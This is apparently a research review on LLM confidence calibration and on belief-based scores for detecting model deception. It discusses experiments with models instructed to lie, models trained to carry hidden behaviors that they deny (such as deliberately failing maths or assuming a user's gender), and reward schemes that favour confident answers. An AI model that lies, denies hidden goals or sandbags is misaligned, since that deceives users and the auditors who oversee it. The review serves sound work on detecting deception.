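Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine, so Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, calibrate a post-trained model without them. They choose the temperature that brings its probabilities as close as possible to those of its base model, since base models are usually well calibrated. The method requires both models' probabilities.

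The difficulty comes from questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose there are two options, the base model gives Canberra 0.60, and the post-trained model gives Sydney 0.83. Matching the base model would require lowering Sydney to 0.40, but no temperature can lower it below 0.50. The best fit for this question is an infinite temperature, which would make the options equally likely on every question. (The condition is more complicated with more than two options.) A few such questions can push the temperature far too high, so Luo, Wang and colleagues fit only on questions where the models agree. On MMLU exam questions, this reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from a temperature fitted on labelled data. The reference can also be a different company's model. With Gemma's base version as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell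 from 0.212 to 0.070.

In *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the typical post-trained model chose a different answer from its base model on 28.9% of the questions in a medical exam and 46.7% of those in a set of maths problems. The method brings these questions back into the fit, but gives each one less weight the more firmly the base model and other base models reject the new answer. Average ECE on the medical exam fell from 6.7 percentage points to 5.1. For a deception score, though, the questions where training changed the answer most need individual correction, and both methods still apply one temperature to all of them.

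A more direct approach is to have the base model score the answer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the post-trained model's response into its base model and takes the average token probability as the score. On trivia questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2 7B. On SQuAD, another set of factual questions, the ECE remained between 0.21 and 0.32, while a temperature fitted on labelled data brought it to 0.10 or less. The method requires the base model's weights and an extra pass through them for every answer. Tan and colleagues also trained a small add-on that avoids the extra pass by translating the post-trained model's internal activity into the base model's, and it works nearly as well.

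In the Sydney example, this method can recover what adjusting the temperature can't, since the base model still gives Sydney only 0.40. But that probability describes the base model. If post-training taught the assistant something new or changed what it believes, the base model's low probability is no evidence that the assistant was lying. It shows what the assistant would have believed if training had changed only how it answers, and an auditor needs to find out whether that is all training changed.

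### Training the model to be calibrated

Developers can also change the model itself. Xiao and colleagues, who trace overconfidence to preference collapse, fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 exam questions with their correct answers, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. The models' ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, while temperature scaling brought it to 0.060–0.113. Most of the gain carried over to a science exam not in the training data.

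A later test by Jin and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original study, was much less favorable. They applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same four models and measured an ECE of about 0.24 on all of them, even on exam questions like those in training. The models also ended up more accurate than in the first test, which fits a warning in the original paper that fine-tuning too far in pursuit of accuracy makes a model overconfident again. The repair seems to depend heavily on when training stops. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on calibration alone, with no reward for correct answers, and it drifted toward random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

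Leng and colleagues worked on stated confidence instead, and propose two remedies for reward models' bias toward high confidence scores. PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with random confidence scores attached, so that it prefers a high score on a response that raters chose and a low score on one that they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

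$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response with the confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If $\bar r$ is 1.0 and $\hat r$ is 1.5, stating 0.9 raises the reward to 1.9 and stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.1. If $\hat r$ is only 0.5, stating 0.9 lowers the reward to 0.1 and stating 0.1 raises it to 0.9.

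Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C needs an answer key, though both need a full run of reinforcement learning. On a common-sense test, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C, with similar accuracy. The model's confidence hardly improved at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Across the six test sets, when the model answered without reasoning first, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 after either method.

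Both methods also use approval as a substitute for truth. If raters prefer "Sydney", the model gets a higher reward for stating it with confidence. The PPO-C formula is linear in $s$, so the confidence that maximizes expected reward is always 0 or 1. Even when an answer's expected reward is only slightly above average, the model does best by stating a confidence of 1.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

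A proper scoring rule avoids that problem, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a correct answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). This gives the reward that Wang and colleagues used, with $z$ for correctness (1 or 0) and $c$ for the stated confidence:

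$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\bigl[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $c=p$, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of success. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. A worse answer therefore lowers the model's expected score, even if the model accurately reports low confidence in it.

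Some other proper scoring rules would reward the model for failing on purpose. If the reward instead used the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, would earn $0.5+\log 0.5\approx-0.19$ on average. An obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn more, because its reward would be 0. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable weight can prevent this for any proper rule with bounded scores.

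The RLCR experiments trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some paragraphs removed so that the answer was often uncertain. After ordinary training for correctness, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. After RLCR, these were 0.03 and 0.69, and accuracy was almost the same. On six other sets of questions, the ECE after RLCR was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but seven times as high as on questions like those in training. RLCR also needs questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people ask assistants.

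Later experiments by Wang and colleagues were less encouraging. After this training, models still tended to state one of a few high numbers. Their RLCR-trained Qwen3 8B did rank answers better than the original model on eight sets of maths problems, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.72, although the AUROC had not risen during training. But its confidence still responded weakly to difficulty, dropping by an average of only 9.7% between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, while accuracy dropped by 39.1%.

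Their remedy, published in September 2026, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's result. If the success rate is 0.6, a correct response gets 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The researchers then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses for each target, so that it learns to write low numbers as readily as high ones. It learns the reasoning only from correct responses. With this extra stage, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Four other training methods also improved. The method requires extra sampling and a second round of training, and an error of 0.18 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

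Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, doubt that training should target stated confidence. They applied RLCR to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and measured an ECE of 0.18 to 0.24 on the kind of question used in training, well above the original 0.03. Stated confidence also varied widely between responses that gave the same answer. In their view, such training calibrates "a reporting interface" without changing the model's uncertainty about the answer.

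They instead train the model's answers, rewarding correct responses for agreeing with one another and wrong responses for disagreeing, so that repetition becomes a sign that an answer is right. They then calculate confidence from the entropy over the responses' meanings. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ECE was 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for RLCR.

### Fitting to truth and measuring belief

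All these methods make confidence match accuracy, whether they estimate accuracy from an answer key, raters' choices or a base model that happens to be well calibrated. Scoring deception requires knowing what the model believes, and a model can firmly believe something false.

Take a yes-or-no question on which a model sincerely holds a misconception with a probability of 0.95. Suppose that only 70% of the answers it gives at that level are correct. A temperature of about 3.5 corrects this by turning 0.95 into 0.70. If the model now states its misconception, its disbelief score is 0.30 instead of 0.05, although nothing about its honesty has changed. The same correction makes a lie look milder:

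| Statement | Disbelief, uncorrected | Disbelief, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception, stated sincerely | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Denial of something the model believes at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The correction would be right if the model really believed its answers at 0.70 and training had inflated the score. It would be wrong if the model really believed them at 0.95 and was simply too sure of itself, as people often are. The gap between a score and accuracy has two parts:

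$$\text{score}-\text{accuracy}=(\text{score}-\text{belief})+(\text{belief}-\text{accuracy})$$

Only the first part is a measurement error, while the second is a fact about the model that a belief score should preserve. A calibration test measures only the sum of the two parts, so a correction fitted to accuracy removes both.

Taken to their limit, such corrections would produce a score of 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. This score would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 1, the best possible results on the standard tests. But it would also give every false statement a disbelief of 1, making an honest mistake indistinguishable from a lie. A single temperature is far from this extreme because it treats all questions alike. More detailed corrections come closer. Luo, Wang and colleagues, for example, fit a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. A subject full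 of popular misconceptions would get a high temperature, so the model's sincere mistakes in that subject would look more like lies than its mistakes elsewhere.

A good reply to this objection is that a temperature never changes which of two answers to a question ranks higher, and for yes-or-no questions it also preserves the order of all the statements. The lie in the table still scores far above the misconception. The correction therefore makes no difference to anyone who needs only the order, such as an auditor who sorts one model's transcripts by suspicion or sets a cut-off from the scores of statements already known to be honest.

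With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by the probability of their top answer. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.50 on one question, with the rest spread equally over three others. On another question, two answers have 0.49 each and the other two have 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2.5, the 0.50 falls to 0.34, but the 0.49 falls only to 0.41.

The reply fails altogether when the scores are on different scales. Suppose one model assigns its own statement a probability of 0.75 and needs no correction, while another assigns its statement 0.95 and needs a temperature of 3.5. Correction raises the second model's disbelief from 0.05 to 0.30, which puts it above the first model's 0.25. The same reversal can happen between versions of one model before and after RLHF, if each version has its own temperature.

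Some corrections change how confidence is measured without fitting the scores to accuracy, such as asking the question in several neutral wordings or presenting the model's answer as a user's. They can't show that a score equals the model's belief, but they don't remove its sincere mistakes from the scores.

### Corrections under pressure

A correction fitted on neutral questions describes how confidence relates to accuracy when the model has no reason to mislead, and pressure can change that relation. If a model gives a denial a probability of 0.95 because the prompt requires it, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the probability to 0.76, but the lower figure still measures compliance. Jin and colleagues put no pressure on the models in their experiment and changed only the kind of question, yet this made a helpful correction harmful for two of the models.

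Fitting the correction on prompts that apply pressure doesn't solve this. Suppose a model denies the truth in 90% of such cases, always giving its answer a probability of 0.95. Its answers are right 10% of the time, but no temperature can take a favored answer below one half, so the best fit makes every score 0.50. A more flexible correction could reverse the score, treating a confident denial as a sign that the claim is true. It would then predict the truth well even where the model was sincerely mistaken, so it wouldn't measure what the model believed. It is safer to measure belief under neutral prompts and apply any correction there.

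Retraining raises another problem, because the auditor no longer measures the model that made the statement. One Llama model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% in a variant of calibration-aware fine-tuning that also trained on the text of the questions. If a retrained model rejects a claim that the original made, it may have learned the answer during retraining. Yu and colleagues also reward wrong answers for disagreeing with each other. A model that used to say "Sydney" every time may then learn to scatter its answers over several cities, which makes a firm misconception look like a guess.

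A developer who retrains a model before releasing it avoids the mismatch, since people then use the calibrated model. But the model's stated confidence then predicts whether the grader will mark the answer correct. If the answer key contains a popular error, RLCR rewards the model for giving that answer with high confidence, even if the model has learned the right one. The stated confidence would then hide the model's disbelief in the popular answer.

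## Tests on statements known to be lies

Calibration tests use neutral questions, but a deception score also has to change when a model says something it believes is false, so testing the score requires known lies. Researchers produce these by instructing models to lie, giving them a motive to lie, or training them to lie.

### Belief and commitment

Asad and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, three open-weight models whose reasoning they could read. They used 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 DeceptionBench scenarios in which a role or an incentive favors misleading someone, and 334 items from MASK. Each model answered under five prompts. One asked only for an answer, and another asked for a correct answer delivered persuasively. The other three asked for a factually incorrect answer that was stated plainly, made to look honest, or made to look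 honest and completely certain.

After answering, the model rated its belief and commitment on separate ten-step scales. For belief, it rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct. For commitment, it rated how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer was true. A sincere speaker's belief and commitment are usually similar, but a liar can firmly defend a claim they think is false.

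GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each response as deceptive or not. Its input included the question, the reasoning, the answer and the benchmark's reference answer, but not the ratings. The table gives the average ratings for deceptive answers to the dilemmas.

| Model | Belief, told to look honest | Commitment, told to look honest | Belief, told to look certain too | Commitment, told to look certain too |
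|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

Across all three benchmarks, average belief in the instructed falsehoods was between 0.05 and 0.12, while average commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Asking for certainty raised commitment for every model on every benchmark but changed belief by at most 0.035. Some of the rise in commitment probably came from the models following instructions, since the prompt told them to "report the highest confidence category you can justify" and the answer form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence". The more informative result is that belief stayed low despite this instruction.

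Since the lowest possible rating is 0.05, GPT-OSS's average of 0.05 means nearly all its ratings were in the bottom step, and Qwen's average of 0.073 means at least 77% of Qwen's were. For instructed lies, the graded measure is almost a yes-or-no label. It can't distinguish an answer the model gives a 9% chance of being true from one it gives a 0.01% chance, so it can't show which of two lies was more blatant.

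In a new conversation without the instruction to lie, Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their answers to the dilemmas 0.050 to 0.054 on average, so they had not just been repeating the instruction. GLM's average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.17 and 0.25.

These ratings are harder to interpret for a dilemma. In one scenario, an emergency doctor must choose between following medical urgency and saving a renowned scientist ahead of a convicted criminal. Saving the scientist may be morally wrong, but it isn't a factual error. Qwen chose it under instruction and rated it "almost certainly incorrect", so a low belief rating can reflect moral disapproval as well as disbelief.

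Readers can normally see how firmly a model defends a claim, but not how likely it rates the claim to be true. Asad and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of deceptive responses and asked which was more likely to influence them. In the 47 comparisons where the two responses differed in commitment and the volunteer had a preference, volunteers chose the response with higher commitment 37 times. One response in each pair came from a fine-tuned version of Qwen, so other differences in wording may have contributed.

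### Deception without an instruction to lie

On DeceptionBench and MASK, the models also deceived in 8% to 57% of responses when the prompt only asked for an answer. These cases are a better test because no instruction tells the model to answer falsely. The table shows the AUROCs of several scores for separating Qwen's and GLM's deceptive responses from the rest, using only the two prompts that did not request a falsehood.

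| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low P(True), in a new conversation | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Low belief was the best detector in every column. On average, commitment exceeded belief only in the deceptive responses, but the difference between the two ratings was a slightly worse detector than belief alone.

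Average token probability did poorly, but it is not a fair test of answer likelihood because it averages over every token in the response, including the reasoning. It therefore measures how predictable the text was rather than how likely the model was to give that answer under a neutral prompt. It beat belief for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench (AUROC 0.754 against 0.600), though GPT-OSS produced only about 30 deceptive responses there.

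GLM's results show that P(True) can be high even for deceptive responses. In a new conversation, under the prompt that only asked for an answer, GLM's stated belief averaged 0.56 for deceptive DeceptionBench responses and 0.81 for the others. Its P(True) for the same groups was 0.89 and 0.93, so stated belief was more useful for telling them apart in this case.

The AUROCs also depend on GPT-5-Nano's labels, which matched the volunteers' majority judgements fairly well. The volunteers judged 94% of the responses it labelled deceptive to be deceptive, and it identified 89% of the responses they judged deceptive. Other language models' labels matched GPT-5-Nano's less closely. In a sample of 600 responses, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label for 82% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 70%.

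The labels and the belief ratings could agree because the model's reasoning influences both. GPT-5-Nano reads that reasoning, and the model rates its belief just after writing it, so an admission there that the answer is false can affect both the label and the rating. In the new conversations, which leave out the reasoning, deceptive responses from Qwen and GLM still received average belief ratings of only 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

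A more serious problem is that GPT-5-Nano also receives the reference answer and usually labels a response that matches it as not deceptive. The deceptive group therefore consists mostly of wrong answers, while the other group includes most of the right ones. A score that only detected false statements would separate the groups well, even if it couldn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. A stricter test would compare the lies only with honest mistakes.

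### Training that raised commitment but not belief

Asad and colleagues also tested the effect of training Qwen to imitate the unethical option in nearly 22,000 ThoughtCrime dilemmas. They call this preference fine-tuning, but it involved no comparisons between responses and no reward, so the results can't show what RLHF or DPO would do to the ratings.

When the model was prompted only for an answer, training raised its commitment by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, which were not part of the training, but hardly changed its average belief. Among the DeceptionBench items on which Qwen deceived both before and after training, the share of responses with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40%. The trained model's belief, measured in a new conversation, still averaged 0.35 for its deceptive DeceptionBench answers, compared with 0.80 for the others.

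The researchers also showed Qwen two of its own responses to the same scenario, one deceptive and one not, and asked which it would be more likely to write. On DeceptionBench, it chose the deceptive one 31% of the time before training and 74% afterwards. Training did not reduce its ability to recognise deception. When shown its deceptive responses one at a time, it called 95% of them deceptive before training and 99% afterwards.

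A model's ability to recognise deception when asked doesn't show that it represented the deception while writing. Asad and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activity of Qwen and GPT-OSS as the models judged whether a response was deceptive, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. When applied to the models' activity while writing, the same classifier did not clearly beat randomly chosen directions. Some random directions also did well on this test, so the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the models failed to represent deception as they wrote.

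### False answers that the model rates as true

Low belief was a weaker sign of lying in the models trained to answer falsely when an irrelevant cue appeared. Asad and colleagues tried twelve combinations of model and cue. In six, the cue worked and the model gave usable ratings. The two that rated their false answers at about 0.85 were the extreme cases among the twelve. The AUROC in this table compares false answers given with the cue to correct answers given without it.

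| Model | Cue | False answers to 200 questions | Average belief in them | AUROC of low belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Woman's name | 97 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Morning time | 160 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Informal greeting | 145 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Morning time | 193 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Woman's name | 188 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Informal greeting | 119 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

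False answers still tended to have lower belief than correct ones in five of the six cases, but low belief identified them far less clearly than it identified instructed lies. In the Qwen case with a woman's name, it did hardly better than guessing.

One explanation is that the model came to believe the false answer whenever the cue was present. Its reasoning usually treated the answer as correct, and GPT-5-Nano found signs of deception in only 11% to 25% of the false answers. If this explanation is right, a disbelief of 0.15 is accurate and the model was not lying.

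The other explanation is that training changed the self-report along with the answer. In ordinary text, people who give an answer usually think it is true, so a model that learns to give a false answer might also learn to rate it as true, whatever information it still has. Without the cue, these models answered about 95% or more of the questions correctly, so they had not lost the facts in general. It would be strange for a belief to reverse when the user has a woman's name, though a model's beliefs may depend on context in ways a person's do not.

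Token probabilities help a little in choosing between the explanations. In the Gemma case with a woman's name, average token probability was 0.82 in responses with false answers and 0.91 in responses with correct ones, even though stated belief was high for both. This slightly favors the second explanation. For Qwen, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89, which fit either explanation. A better test would keep the cue and give the model a task that depends on the fact without asking about it directly.

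### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues used tasks of this kind to check whether models trained to lie held the beliefs they denied. They built 13 models, each with a hidden behavior that it denies when asked. Some assume the user is a woman, and others deliberately get maths questions wrong in English. To build each one, the researchers wrote instructions for the behavior, recorded a model following them, had another model tidy the transcripts, and trained the original model on the tidied transcripts without the instructions.

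They compared lies from these models with lies told on instruction. For the instructed lies, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and then told it to lie. One of their detectors uses token probabilities. After the model makes a statement, it is asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier looks for a pattern in its probabilities of "yes" and "no". Two other detectors use the model's internal activity, either during the statement or as it answers the question "did you lie?".

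The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Internal activity during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
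| Internal activity at "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The detectors lost less of their ability to rank statements than the balanced accuracy suggests. Each used a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, and that cut-off worked badly for the trained models. But the classifier based on token probabilities had poor balanced accuracy and also ranked statements poorly.

Training may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues put the instructions for the gender behavior back into the prompt, the two detectors with a balanced accuracy near 0.5 did almost as badly as before. These detectors seem to do poorly on denials of hidden behavior in general, not only those that come from training. The "did you lie?" detector kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, so its drop probably comes from training.

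### Certifying a lie requires a lie detector

A low score on these tests counts against a detector only if the models were really lying. Cooney and colleagues kept only denials in which the model's reasoning revealed the belief, such as a remark that it knew the user was female. Because the training data included such reasoning, the models might have learned to write it without believing it. The researchers therefore also used tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. In one, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. An older version of Qwen assumed the gender it had learned in 60% of such tasks, and a newer version did so in 78%.

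This procedure is circular, since the test set can contain only lies that someone could already catch by reading the reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. Only those 60 enter the test, so a judge that reads the reasoning could score 100% while missing 40 of the original lies. A judge of this kind had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that to how they chose the cases.

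Belief scores have the same problem. If researchers classify a statement as a lie because the model gives the opposite answer under a neutral prompt, a disbelief score computed from neutral answers will be high for nearly every test case by construction. Testing the score properly requires other evidence of what the model believes.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) treats clear evidence in the conversation, such as a tool's output that states a fact, as a sign that the model believes that fact. Researchers can then establish that a model lied without asking it anything, but this method doesn't help when a model denies a goal it learned in training.

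They studied such denials in seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained and one of their own. After each denial, they removed the model's reasoning from the conversation, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. The lies were denials of the model's real goal, and the honest statements were denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC for distinguishing the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, with a median of 0.91. Token probabilities can therefore contain a good deal of information about trained lies when the question is about the statement itself.

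The score was not always usable, even when it ranked statements well. With a cut-off that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, it detected a median of 39% of the lies. For a model trained to be uncritical towards Anthropic researchers, it detected only 7%, despite an AUROC of 0.85. The selection problem also remains, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning.

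For the model that deliberately fails at maths, the self-report had an AUROC of 0.72, and a classifier that reads internal activity had only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model may not believe it has the goal of failing when someone merely asks about it. When they included an example of the behavior in the conversation, the classifier's AUROC rose to 0.93. Without an independent measure of belief, nobody can tell whether the lower score reflects missed lies or denials that the model believed.

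Belief can also change with a single line of the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users. The model tells both groups that it has no hidden goal, which is a lie only when said to enterprise customers. The internal classifier separated the denials to enterprise customers from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.745 for the denials to free users. An auditor who measured belief in a conversation marked "free" could wrongly conclude that the enterprise denial was sincere.

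Role-play makes it even harder to tell whose belief a detector measures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight published classifiers of internal activity on 8,916 responses. Many of the classifiers did not reliably flag the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. If a classifier follows the character's beliefs, it will treat a false statement as sincere when the character believes it.

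### Confident errors despite knowledge

Kim and colleagues' paraphrase experiments showed that ordinary rewording can make a model miss a fact it knows. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To establish what each model knew, they first showed it three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. They counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and as unknown if all six were wrong, and left out the roughly 3% to 5% of questions with mixed results.

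The researchers then asked the known questions again with different instructions and one worked example. Some prompts included instructions to answer truthfully, while others imitated ordinary users or described a weak student taking a test. The models now got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

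To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. This adjustment can bring out information a model already has but can't add information it lacks. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification overall, but most errors of both kinds remained, so the method can't confirm that a model knew a particular answer.

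A model can pass the six-answer test without a firm belief. The randomness setting was 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. If a model gives two possible one-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the more likely answer rises to 0.94, and there is a 74% chance that all five random attempts give it. Some of the errors may therefore concern facts that the model held only moderately strongly.

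Simhi and colleagues next measured how certain the models were of their wrong answers to known questions. They used the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and the entropy over meanings. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors, which tends to put errors on the uncertain side. Even so, on average 9% to 43% of these errors counted as certain, depending on the model, question set and measure. The share of all answers to known questions is smaller. If a model answers 9% of known questions wrongly and 40% of those errors are certain, fewer than 4% of its answers to known questions are both wrong and certain.

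Certainty and knowledge therefore need separate measurements. Simhi and colleagues combine them as follows:

| | Wrong answer with high certainty | Wrong answer with low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model does not know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A single certainty score separates confident answers from hesitant ones, but it doesn't show whether the model knows the correct answer. A confident wrong answer could come from a model that knows better or from one that has learned a falsehood, and a hesitant one could reflect ignorance or trouble retrieving a known fact. Training also affects certainty. About 20% of the errors that Mistral made on questions it knew the answer to had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of such errors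 had a probability of at least 0.9.

Certainty misalignment is the most troublesome case for a deception score because it looks like a lie. The model consistently gives the right answer under one neutral prompt but confidently gives a wrong one under another. If the score measures belief with the first prompt, disbelief in the wrong answer will be close to 1. Yet the second prompt may only have asked for accurate facts, which gives the model no obvious motive to deceive. These errors also recur across prompts more often than chance predicts, so repeating the test will not always remove them.

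A test that treats every reversal as a lie will overcount lies. If rewording alone reverses 3% to 14% of known answers, it could account for much of the 13.1% lie rate that MASK recorded for Llama 3.2 1B, but for much less of GPT-4o's 44.5%. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. Researchers can measure how often rewording alone reverses answers by adding a reworded prompt with no incentive to mislead, then check how much more often the model contradicts its neutral answer when there is an incentive.
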